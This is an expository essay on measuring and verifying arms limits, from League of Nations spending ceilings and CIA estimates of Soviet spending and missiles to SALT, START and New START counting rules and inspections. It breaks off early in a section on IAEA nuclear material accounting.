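The draft convention of December 1930 proposed limits on military spending as well as a total tonnage for each navy. One limit covered a state's total annual spending on its land, sea and air forces. Two narrower limits covered the purchase, manufacture and upkeep of weapons, one for the army and one for the navy. Each state would also publish its spending on these weapons by category. The League of Nations commission that wrote the draft left the amounts blank for a later conference to fill in.

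For armies, the spending limit was partly a fallback, because governments were less willing to limit the number of weapons they held. The commission adopted spending limits by 16 votes to 3, but it split 9 to 9 on limiting land weapons directly and voted 11 to 9 against combining the two methods.

A committee of officials and officers from twelve countries then spent thirteen months studying whether such limits were workable. The League of Nations' *Report of the Technical Committee* (1933) defined defence spending as the cost of creating, maintaining and training forces in peacetime, plus measures "immediately connected with preparations for national mobilisation". Subsidies to arms firms counted, as did payments to other firms to adapt their plant for war production, but general spending that merely added to a country's war potential did not. The German member objected that nobody could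 separate some large items from war potential, so each state would decide for itself whether to report them. Leaving out war potential was a serious gap, because a spending total that omits most of a country's industry is a much better measure of its peacetime forces than of its capacity to mobilise.

The committee chose to count payments actually made, since a budget voted in advance is only an estimate. It added the value of weapons delivered but not yet paid for, to stop states from buying on credit. Every state would enter its figures in the same form, the Model Statement, with a second table showing where each figure came from in its national accounts.

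The committee thought an outside body could check most countries' total military spending quite accurately against published accounts, but could check its components much less accurately. Armies and air forces shared depots and services, and many state factories did not keep separate records of their spending on each type of weapon. The committee concluded that most countries could not publish exact spending by category of weapon. Under New START, by contrast, inspectors confirmed a total by checking individual items.

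### Prices, pay and hidden spending

Any ceiling on military spending has to account for changes in the value of money. To illustrate this, the committee applied real exchange rates to two imaginary budgets that stayed the same for two years: £100 million for Britain and 12.5 billion francs for France. The second year began just after Britain left the gold standard in 1931.

| | October 1930 to September 1931 | October 1931 to September 1932 | Apparent change |
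|---|---|---|---|
| British spending in pounds (million) | 100 | 100 | none |
| British spending in francs (million) | 12,380 | 9,100 | −26.5% |
| British spending in dollars (million) | 483 | 360 | −25% |
| French spending in francs (million) | 12,500 | 12,500 | none |
| French spending in pounds (million) | 101 | 140 | +38.6% |

Prices inside both countries had barely moved, so each could have bought about as much in the second year as in the first. The committee therefore wanted each state's limit set in its own currency. Changes in domestic prices could still make a fixed limit looser or tighter, so the committee proposed that a permanent commission adjust the limits on request.

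Differences in pay also distorted the totals. A volunteer army must offer wages that attract recruits, while a conscript army can pay its men almost nothing. The committee left out the value of unpaid conscript service because no payment appeared in any account. Two countries with armies of the same size could therefore report very different totals. This mattered to Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had restricted to a small professional army while its neighbours kept conscription.

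Even identical weapons could have different prices. The committee found that two British torpedo boats from the Portsmouth dockyard cost about £226 a ton, while two from the private firm Vickers cost about £200. A state could also grow stronger while spending less. After finishing a fortress, it could spend part of the former construction budget on artillery to put inside and save the rest.

The committee concluded that military spending could not be used to compare one country's armaments with another's. But it thought that if a single country's pay, prices and military organisation did not change much from year to year, successive returns would give "a good idea of the variations in armaments".

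The League of Nations committee paid too little attention to hidden spending. It knew that civil ministries, colonies and local authorities paid for some military activity, but it thought the sums were small. A supervisory commission could ask a state to explain a suspicious entry, but most members saw no need for it to demand unpublished documents, and the committee did not want investigators to search a state's accounts for something to investigate. The permanent commission could also hear complaints and use information from other responsible sources, according to the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932), but it could only report and had no power to decide what should follow. These checks would have shown whether a state's return agreed with its accounts. They were much weaker at showing whether the return was complete, because the two could agree even if both left out a fund.

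The accounts were also late. Of the nineteen countries the committee examined fully, three (France, Belgium and Romania) had published no audited accounts for several years. The committee wanted each return within fourteen months of the end of the financial year. Even on that timetable, a gun bought in the first month of the year might not appear in the evidence for more than two years, about as long as it took to build a battleship. Estimates published when a parliament voted the budget would have given earlier warning, but the committee did not accept them as proof of compliance.

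Governments disagreed about the scheme in May 1933. The League of Nations' *Report of the National Defence Expenditure Commission to the General Commission* (1933) lists eighteen delegations, including France and Poland, that thought an immediate limit on total spending was possible. Germany, Italy, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and Cuba wanted four or five years of compulsory publication first. They argued that unstable currencies could make any system of adjustment fail, and pointed out that some states' accounts were up to nineteen years late. Supporters replied that only a collapse like the German mark's in 1923 would make adjustment unworkable, and that France and Belgium had now promised to publish on time.

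The promises addressed part of the complaint about accounts. The answer on currencies was weaker, because the United States had left the gold standard only weeks earlier and nobody knew what would follow. Britain reserved its opinion, but all the delegations agreed that states could publish their spending under supervision. The committee then drafted the forms for this in the League of Nations' *Instruments Necessary for the Application of a System of Publicity* (1933).

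### How the CIA built a Soviet total

The League's committee had accounts to read, although its Soviet member stopped attending in July 1932. Forty years later, the Soviet Union still published almost nothing about its military spending beyond a single annual figure. That figure stayed at around 17 to 18 billion roubles in the 1970s, while Soviet forces acquired new missiles, ships and aircraft. Western analysts concluded that the figure left out much of the cost of weapons and research.

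One remedy was to correct the official figure. Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, a study for the American National War College, added 8 per cent to cover interior ministry and KGB troops, and half the Soviet science budget to cover hidden military research. These additions raised the average growth of Soviet spending between 1947 and 1973 from 5 to 7 per cent a year. He defined an arms race partly by growth of at least 5 per cent a year, a threshold the official figures only just met. He warned against strict comparisons of the two countries' budgets, but expected errors to distort the long-term trend less than the level in any one year.

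The CIA did not start from the Soviet budget at all. It used what it called the building-block method:

1. Analysts listed Soviet forces, including army divisions, ships, aircraft, missiles and the people who operated them. Much of this came from satellite photographs and intercepted signals.
2. For each part of the force they estimated what the Soviet Union had bought that year and what it needed to keep the force running, such as fuel, spare parts and repairs.
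3. They priced each item. For a dollar estimate, they asked what it would cost to make the Soviet design in an American factory, and they priced Soviet soldiers at American rates of pay. For a rouble estimate, they used Soviet prices where they knew them. Elsewhere they converted dollar costs with ratios taken from goods whose price they knew in both currencies.
4. They multiplied quantities by prices and added up the results.

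Research and development did not fit the method well, because a laboratory does not produce a countable product each year. The agency estimated this spending separately, largely from Soviet statistics on science, and had less confidence in the result.

The invented example below reduces the calculation to four items. The last two columns show what happens if analysts discover that each weapon costs twice as many roubles as they thought.

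| | Number | Old price (million roubles) | Old cost (million) | New price (million roubles) | New cost (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks bought | 2,000 | 0.2 | 400 | 0.4 | 800 |
| Fighters bought | 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Submarines bought | 10 | 40 | 400 | 80 | 800 |
| Groups of 1,000 soldiers | 1,000 | 0.4 | 400 | 0.4 | 400 |
| Total | | | 2,200 | | 4,000 |

The CIA's total thus rested on an item-by-item count. Analysts counted weapons such as tanks and submarines and used prices to add them together, rather than observing Soviet spending directly. Any errors in the counts, including those in American missile estimates, carried over into the total, and each price introduced a further error.

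The method also provided much less early warning than a measure of inputs should, because a new missile plant would have most of its effect on the total only when analysts counted the missiles it produced.

### The 1976 revision: same weapons, higher cost

Until the mid-1970s the CIA estimated that defence took about 6 to 8 per cent of Soviet national output. In 1976 it raised the figure to between 11 and 13 per cent. It now put 1975 spending at 50 to 55 billion roubles in 1970 prices, about twice its earlier estimate for that year.

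Most of the change came from prices. New intelligence about what Soviet ministries paid for weapons showed that the agency had set rouble costs much too low. Analysts had overestimated the efficiency of Soviet arms factories. In the invented example, the number of tanks, fighters and submarines stays the same while estimated spending rises by 82 per cent. If national output is 32 billion roubles, defence's share of it rises from about 7 to 12.5 per cent.

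The revision raised the estimated cost of Soviet forces, but the agency made only small changes to its estimates of the forces themselves. A higher cost estimate did not mean that those forces were more dangerous, so some American commentators were wrong to take the revision as evidence that the Soviet Union had been building twice as fast as anyone knew. Estimates made in dollars also changed little, because they depended on the estimates of Soviet forces and on American costs.

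The revised estimate changed the picture of Soviet mobilisation. A government that devotes an eighth of its output to defence gives up far more for its forces than one that devotes a fifteenth. The higher share could be a sign of greater determination, but it also meant that the Soviet Union had less unused capacity for a further build-up than the old figure suggested, and would find a long competition harder to sustain. The share of output does not settle which mattered more.

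The share also depends on an estimate of national output, which the CIA had to construct as well. Jennings noted that one alternative method made Soviet output 10 to 15 per cent larger and the defence share correspondingly smaller. A share of 12 per cent, for example, would fall to about 10.5 to 11 per cent without any change in military spending.

### The 1983 revision: a slowdown noticed late

For years the CIA reported that Soviet defence spending was growing by about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In 1983 it told Congress that growth had been only about 2 per cent a year since 1976. Procurement, the purchase of new weapons and equipment, had hardly grown over that period.

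Unlike the 1976 revision, this one concerned quantities as well as costs. The Soviet Union had not increased its weapons purchases as fast as analysts had expected. The agency suggested several reasons, including industrial bottlenecks, technical problems with new designs and possibly a deliberate decision by Soviet leaders.

But an arsenal can grow while procurement stays flat. Suppose an army has 40,000 tanks, buys 2,500 a year and scraps 1,500. After seven years it has 47,000 tanks, many of them newer than the ones it scrapped. Soviet procurement had levelled off at a high rate, so the forces kept receiving large quantities of modern equipment. Deliveries can also fall while spending stays constant. If each new fighter costs twice as much as the old model, the same budget buys half as many.

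The agency first reported the slowdown in full about seven years after it began. One likely cause of the delay is that analysts could not yet observe everything factories had delivered in the latest years, so they based their estimates for those years partly on forecasts. If they assumed a new model would enter production on time and it did not, they recorded growth that had not happened.

The League's committee and Jennings had both expected the trend in one country's spending to be more reliable than a comparison between countries. That is true when the errors stay constant. An analyst who sets every price at half its true value each year still gets the right growth rate. The error in the forecasts for recent years was not constant, and it made the growth rate wrong by more than half.

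### The index-number problem

The CIA also published comparisons of Soviet and American defence activity. In the late 1970s it calculated that the Soviet effort was 40 to 50 per cent larger than the American one when both were priced in dollars, but closer to 30 per cent larger when both were priced in roubles. The forces were the same in both calculations, so the difference between the two estimates came from the prices.

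Economists call this the index-number problem. It arises whenever someone adds up different goods whose relative prices differ between two countries. Suppose each side has only infantry battalions and fighters. In the United States, a battalion costs as much per year as a new fighter. In the Soviet Union, labour is cheap and advanced equipment is expensive, so a fighter costs as much as five battalions.

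| | Soviet Union | United States | Price in dollars (million) | Price in roubles (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalions | 400 | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| Fighters | 100 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Total in dollars (million) | 5,000 | 4,000 | | |
| Total in roubles (million) | 1,800 | 2,400 | | |

The Soviet effort is 25 per cent larger than the American at American prices and 25 per cent smaller at Soviet prices. Both calculations are correct. Each country tends to use more of what it can get cheaply, so the other country's prices make its effort look bigger. A common compromise is to multiply the two ratios and take the square root, which here gives √(1.25 × 0.75), or about 0.97, close to equality. This treats both price lists equally, but it does not give the true ratio of strength, because prices do not show whether a battalion is worth a fighter in war.

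In the same example, a rise in American pay can also widen the Soviet lead in spending even if neither side adds soldiers. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and had to pay volunteers more. Suppose that this doubles the cost of an American battalion to 20 million dollars. Because Soviet battalions are priced at American rates, their estimated cost doubles too. The Soviet total rises to 9,000 million dollars and the American total to 6,000 million, so the Soviet lead grows from 25 to 50 per cent.

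Franklyn Holzman, an economist at Tufts University, became the best-known critic of these comparisons. He argued that dollar prices exaggerated the Soviet effort, above all because they valued millions of poorly paid conscripts at the wages of American volunteers. He thought the rouble comparison did not correct this enough. Some of the most advanced American weapons had no ordinary rouble price because the Soviet Union could not make them, or could have made them only at enormous cost, so the agency had to price them with ratios drawn largely from simpler goods. Holzman believed realistic rouble prices would have made the American effort look much larger and might have removed the Soviet lead. He also complained that comparing only the superpowers left out America's wealthy allies and the Soviet forces stationed against China.

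The agency replied that it had always acknowledged the index-number problem and had made the rouble comparison for that reason. The Soviet Union was still ahead in that comparison, so the choice of currency affected the size of its lead but did not create it. The agency added that it presented dollar costs as a measure of the resources behind each country's forces, never of which would win a war.

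This reply was sound, but it did not answer Holzman's point about missing prices. A rouble comparison can set a lower bound on the Soviet lead only if it prices American weapons correctly, and nobody could do that for the most advanced ones. His argument means that a lead of 30 per cent was far less certain than it appeared. It does not prove that the United States was ahead, since he could not observe the missing prices any better than the agency could. The warning about military strength was correct, though politicians who wanted a larger American budget could easily leave it out.

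### What the figures could support

The estimates were most useful for judging the burden of defence on the Soviet economy. After 1976 an American official could reasonably conclude that this burden was about twice the American one and that it took scarce resources from civilian investment. The error in the estimates mattered little for this purpose, because the official would have concluded much the same whether defence took 11 or 13 per cent of the economy.

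Spending estimates could also support a broad judgement that the Soviet Union was making a large and sustained effort, which was relevant to the general size of Western budgets, but they could not support fine adjustments. In 1977 the NATO governments agreed to aim for real increases of about 3 per cent a year, partly in response to growing Soviet forces. That is slower growth than a rival's 4 or 5 per cent, but faster than 2 per cent. Six years later, the CIA lowered its estimate of Soviet spending growth from above 3 per cent to below it.

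The spending total was little help in planning particular forces. Jennings found that the Soviet Union cut its military manpower heavily between 1956 and 1959 but reduced spending only moderately. When spending rose sharply in 1961–63 and 1967–69, manpower did not rise much. He took this as a sign that the Soviet Union was shifting from troops to advanced weapons. A general deciding how many anti-tank weapons or interceptors to buy needed to know about that shift, which was visible only in the separate counts of men and equipment. The CIA had such counts before it converted them into roubles.

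A treaty limit on spending would have needed the most precision. In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed at the United Nations that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 per cent. The CIA later estimated Soviet spending at 50 to 55 billion roubles, about three times the published budget, so the two governments did not agree on the starting figure. A 10 per cent cut would have been about 5 billion roubles, no larger than the uncertainty in the CIA's estimate. American analysts would have had to go back to counting weapons to find out whether the cut had happened.

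## Soviet and American missiles: from production estimates to counting each launcher

By the 1970s the CIA could estimate the cost of Soviet missiles because satellite images had already shown how many launchers there were. In the late 1950s it had no such count, so American intelligence agencies had to forecast the size of the Soviet force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet soil. They based their forecasts largely on what they thought Soviet factories could produce, much as the Admiralty had in 1909. Their forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high.

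### A forecast without a count

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it launched the first artificial satellite. That December, the American intelligence agencies jointly judged in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after its first ten, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. A briefing dated the next day, the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), put the first ten between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The 500 might therefore be ready as early as mid-1960.

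These figures described production capacity. The agencies had defined a "substantial" force as 500 missiles and asked how soon Soviet industry could supply it. In their 1958 revision, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, now published by the State Department, they added a footnote warning that they had picked the numbers arbitrarily and were not predicting what the Soviet Union would want or have. They knew of at least four long-range test flights but had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy the missiles.

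The footnote had little effect on the public argument. In 1959 the secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. The expected Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints an internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter that follows the estimates from year to year.

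The first evidence against a rapid build-up came from flight tests, which American radars and listening posts could track. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but there had been only 15 by late August. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the agencies adopted that view in their next estimates. In February 1960 they forecast the number of missiles on launchers. Parkinson and Potter compare that forecast with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

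| | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The low end of the joint forecast matched the output of one missile plant and the high end matched the output of two. The agencies also tried to work out how many missiles Soviet planners would want. In the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 could severely damage American bomber bases. They saw no sign of the crash programme this would require, so they forecast a smaller force. But they still had no evidence that Soviet planners were aiming for any particular number, so the forecast rested on guesses about both factories and motives.

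Senators were suspicious of the change. McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, had told Congress that the agencies now considered what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing in January 1960 by demanding to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. Estimates based on intentions were less alarming, but they depended on knowing Soviet plans.

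### Missing evidence

In the first half of 1960, the agencies examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, used American experience to estimate that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. Large parts of the Soviet Union had not been photographed, which could explain why nobody had found the launch sites, but it was much harder to explain how so much activity could have left no other trace.

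The Air Force thought the searchers were missing the evidence, while the Army's intelligence chief took the lack of evidence as a sign that there were fewer missiles. In a dissenting footnote to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, completed in August 1960, he complained that his colleagues had set aside these "negative indications" as insufficient and so had arrived at an unrealistically high figure. He was right, but failing to find something is informative only if the search would probably have found it, and nobody could show that in 1960.

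Unable to agree, the agencies drew up three possible Soviet programmes. The Army and Navy chose the one with 200 launchers by mid-1963, the director of central intelligence the one with 400, and the Air Force the one with 700. Bird and Bird point out that the military services expected the estimates to affect their shares of the defence budget, and that the Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet force, produced the highest figures. Self-interest does not fully explain the overestimates, however, since even the lowest programme was more than twice the actual figure of 91.

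### What the satellites found

In August 1960 the first successful American reconnaissance satellite, part of the CORONA programme, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. The pictures were blurred but covered a huge area. In December another satellite photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The intelligence agencies took months to absorb this, and according to State Department records, their estimates of Soviet strength in mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125.

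Launch sites in the field closely resembled the installations at the Tyuratam test range, so analysts who had studied the range could recognise similar sites in photographs. By September 1961 the agencies had identified five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, only three of which they had previously suspected. Many other suspected areas contained no complex.

On 21 September the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). They thought they had good coverage of just over half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and set the upper figure high enough to allow for a few undetected complexes. The Air Force dissented again and kept its estimate of about 50. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had already told his handlers that the missile gap was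 a hoax and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was exaggerating his strength.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former government adviser, as writing that the 1961 estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs. The September 1961 estimate did not go that low. The figure of four launchers appears in a later estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). The difference matters because a government reading the 1961 estimate could reasonably have planned for 25 missiles, though that was still few enough to end the argument.

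The Soviet Union had built few ICBMs because its first model, the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It was huge, needed elaborate support facilities and used extremely cold liquid fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. American analysts inferred that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller successor. The Soviet Union did have the production capacity that worried Washington, but much of it had gone into weapons that could not reach the United States. The September estimate put the number of operational Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them aimed at Europe. A total for all Soviet missile production would not have separated medium-range missiles from ICBMs, the distinction that mattered most to an American planner.

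Once analysts could see sites under construction, they could also forecast quite well. In September 1961 they estimated how many complexes were under way and how long each would take to finish, and predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. The actual figure was 91. This method works only about two years ahead, because analysts cannot photograph a site before construction begins. For longer forecasts, the agencies again had to guess at Soviet intentions. In 1963 they forecast 400 to 700 launchers for mid-1969 and doubted that the Soviet Union was trying to match the United States in numbers. By 1969 it had more than 1,000.

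Meanwhile, the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after the first Soviet satellites. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* counted ten American Atlas ICBMs, no more than five of them working at once, and two submarines with 16 Polaris missiles each, against a supposed 50 Soviet ICBMs. By Ellsberg's count, the United States had about 40 ICBMs in the autumn of 1961. It went on to deploy 1,054, including 1,000 of the new Minuteman type, and 656 missiles on submarines. The false forecast helped start these programmes but does not fully explain their size, because the Kennedy administration settled on 1,000 Minutemen after it knew that the gap did not exist.

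### SALT I and the launchers that satellites could see

The 1960 estimates already used launchers rather than missiles as their main measure. A missile is fairly easy to hide in a warehouse, but it is of little use without a launcher and supporting facilities such as fuel stores, guidance equipment and crew housing. Later missiles were kept in underground silos, which took many months to dig, or in the tubes of submarines, which came from a few known shipyards. An American estimate of 1 October 1972, now on the document website The Black Vault, listed 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers, 516 submarine launchers and 195 heavy bombers and tankers. In 1961 the agencies had disagreed about whether there were a few launchers or more than a hundred.

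This is why the first agreement to limit these forces limited launchers. Under the SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their ICBM launchers at the number already built or under construction, 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet. Each could add submarine launchers, up to 710 and 950 respectively, if it scrapped older launchers. The agreement provided for no inspections. Each side would check the other with its own satellites, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were monitoring. Baker notes that the earliest treaties of this kind depended largely on satellite images. For the Soviet leadership, relying on satellites had the advantage of exposing nothing that the Americans could not already photograph, so it avoided most of the trade-off between transparency and security.

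The weakness of the agreement was that a satellite could see a silo but could not see how many warheads were on the missile inside. Both countries were developing missiles that could drop several warheads on separate targets. The United States replaced 550 single-warhead Minutemen with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads. The calculation is simple:

550 × 3 − 550 × 1 = 1,100

The United States gained 1,100 warheads on land without adding a launcher, and it complied with SALT I throughout. It gained far more at sea by putting Poseidon missiles, with about ten warheads each, into the 496 tubes of 31 submarines.

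The negotiators knew about the problem. In 1970 the United States had proposed a ban on testing and deploying multiple warheads, enforced by inspections. The Soviet Union rejected inspections and proposed a production ban that would have left it free to carry out the tests it had not yet done. Neither side accepted the other's proposal. Competition shifted to warheads much as it had shifted to cruisers after 1922, but this time the more important activity was also harder to observe.

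A count of launchers could also miss spare missiles, since the 1961 estimate had suggested that Soviet crews could reload a launcher and fire again some hours later. Reloading mattered less as silos replaced open pads and each side expected the other to destroy its silos early in a war.

### Counting warheads by type, and by weight

The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited each country to a combined total of 2,400 ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total, no more than 1,320 could be launchers of multiple-warhead missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Of those, no more than 1,200 could be missile launchers, and no more than 820 of the missile launchers could be on land. Each country could choose its own mix within these limits. The United States never ratified the treaty, but both governments said they would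 observe its limits, and Washington did so until 1986.

The negotiators still could not look inside the missiles, so they agreed on a rule based on flight tests. Once either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, whatever it carried. Every launcher of a type that had held such a missile counted as a launcher of multiple-warhead missiles. At two Soviet bases, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like silos for missiles with six warheads, so the negotiators counted them all as silos for six-warhead missiles. The rule exaggerated some forces, but each side could apply it using evidence from its own satellites and radars.

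START, signed in 1991, limited warheads as well as launchers. Each side could have up to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying up to 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 of those on ballistic missiles. This treaty too counted missiles by type, so each Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, the number the two governments had agreed on for that type.

American negotiators worried that the SS-18 could carry more than ten warheads. It had a throw-weight of 8.8 metric tons, compared with 1.15 tons for a Minuteman III. A government that left the treaty could add warheads to such a missile much faster than it could build new missiles and silos. The treaty limited this kind of breakout by capping each side's combined throw-weight at 3,600 tons, which restricted what the missiles could carry later as well as at the time. The Soviet Union had to cut nearly half of its roughly 6,600 tons, while the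 United States, with about 2,400 tons, already complied.

Under a separate limit, the Soviet Union had to halve its 308 SS-18s. The remaining 154 would have made up less than a tenth of the missiles and bombers it was allowed, but at 1,355 tons they would have used more than a third of its permitted throw-weight. Neither figure measures military strength very well, because accuracy matters a great deal against a hardened silo and American engineers had deliberately built smaller, more accurate missiles. Throw-weight was a good measure of how many warheads a force might one day carry, which was its only purpose in the treaty.

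New START (2010) dropped the throw-weight limit and replaced the fixed number of warheads assigned to each type of missile with a count of the warheads actually mounted. It kept a fixed number for bombers, counting each as one warhead even though an American B-52 could carry up to 20 cruise missiles. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers in peacetime, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero.

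To see the effect of these rules, suppose a country has 100 silo-based missiles that were tested with ten warheads each but carry only four. It also has 30 bombers that can each carry 16 nuclear cruise missiles. START counted each Soviet bomber of this kind as eight warheads.

| Agreement | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Missile launchers | 100 |
| SALT II | Missile launchers and bombers | 130 |
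| START | 10 warheads per missile, 8 per bomber | 1,240 |
| New START | 4 warheads per missile, 1 per bomber | 430 |

The country would have 880 warheads if it loaded its bombers for war, and 1,480 if it also filled its missiles. New START gives the most accurate figure for the missiles as they stand, so a state worried about a surprise attack tomorrow would prefer its count. START gives a better idea of what the force could become, so a state worried about a build-up over the next two years should probably prefer that count instead.

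### How inspectors checked a limit of 1,550

Because New START counted the warheads on each missile, neither government could verify compliance by satellite alone. They had to give each other the missing information and allow each other to check it. The verification system had four parts.

- Twice a year, each side gave the other a full set of data on its missiles, launchers and bombers and where they were, with the number of warheads deployed.
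- The serial number on each missile and heavy bomber, called its unique identifier, stayed with it for life.
- Each side notified the other of changes, generally within five days. It gave 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory.
- Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Ten could be at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots, test ranges and sites where crews converted or destroyed old launchers.

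At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile. The hosts opened its front section and let them count the warheads, which could stay under covers that hid their design. If the hosts said an object on the missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

Each side had to declare how many warheads were on every missile, and the other side's inspectors checked a few of those numbers at random. The inspectors never counted anything close to 1,550 warheads. For example, if a country declared 300 missiles with four warheads each and inspectors opened eight missiles a year, they would check 32 of the 1,200 declared warheads.

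| Secret change | Extra warheads | Chance of discovery in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One extra warhead on 150 missiles | 150 | over 99% |
| One extra warhead on 30 missiles | 30 | about 57% |
| Four extra warheads on 8 missiles | 32 | about 20% |
| One extra warhead on 3 missiles | 3 | about 8% |

The check is much more likely to catch a large violation than a small one, which suits a treaty about strategic balance. Detection is less likely if the cheating government concentrates the extra warheads on a few missiles. But a government that tries this has to avoid detection every year, and after three years the chance of discovering even the 32 warheads is nearly half. Inspectors could also improve these odds by using satellite photographs and other intelligence to choose a base that looked suspicious.

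The identifiers helped inspectors check whether the declared list was complete, which a random sample from that list cannot test. A single sighting of a missile whose number was missing from the database, or belonged to a missile that should have been elsewhere, would be evidence of a violation. A secret missile therefore had to stay away from every declared site for its whole life, including the places where crews could normally store, service and test it. Satellites monitored the rest of the country, though imperfectly. These measures could not prove that no secret missiles existed, but they would have made a hidden force large enough to matter very difficult to run.

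By early 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged about 25,000 notifications, but they still disagreed about which launchers and bombers to count. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia declared 1,444 warheads, 527 deployed missiles and bombers, and 779 launchers and bombers in all when the limits took effect in 2018. Russia accused the United States of exceeding the ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers by 101. The United States had left out 56 submarine tubes and 41 B-52s because it had converted them so that they could no longer launch nuclear weapons. Russia did not accept the conversions as adequate. Both governments knew exactly which tubes and aircraft were in dispute, so they needed an agreed test for when a converted launcher no longer counts rather than more intelligence.

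### Expiry in February 2026

Inspections halted during the COVID-19 pandemic, long before the treaty expired, and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). In February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped supplying data, though it promised to respect the numerical limits. For the treaty's last three years, each side again depended mainly on its own intelligence. Even so, the State Department estimated in January 2026 that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* (2026).

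New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump wanted a new treaty. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, as saying that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate". He objected that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. According to TRT World, China has about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each. China refuses to join talks while the difference is so large.

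Some restraint continued without a treaty. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said later in February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) reports that Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That article comes from the same Russian state outlet, and such an agreement does not cap anybody's warheads.

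Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, so a large programme of new launchers would be hard to hide. Satellites are much less useful for checking Lavrov's promise. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warns in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) that each country could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles for fear that the other is doing the same. An American Trident missile typically carries four or five warheads and has room for eight. Putting two more on each of 200 missiles would add 400 warheads, over a quarter of the old limit, without adding any launchers.

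Russia and the United States have thus returned to roughly the kind of monitoring used in 1972, but with much better cameras. They also have a detailed record of each other's forces up to early 2023, which becomes less reliable each year as crews move, replace and reload the missiles it lists.

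## Nuclear material: accounting for a total with known measurement error

Each missile under New START kept one serial number for life. Nuclear fuel also starts out as numbered items, in metal assemblies that an inspector can count. But a reprocessing plant, which recovers plutonium from used fuel, chops up the assemblies and dissolves them in acid. Checking whether plutonium has gone missing then means measuring liquids and powders instead of counting assemblies, and every measurement has some error.

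The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks those measurements. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The agency's statisticians have studied the error in this total far more carefully than the naval powers studied the error in tonnage, so it is possible to work out how large a theft the accounts could miss.

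### The balance and the significant quantity

In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) gives the basic calculation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

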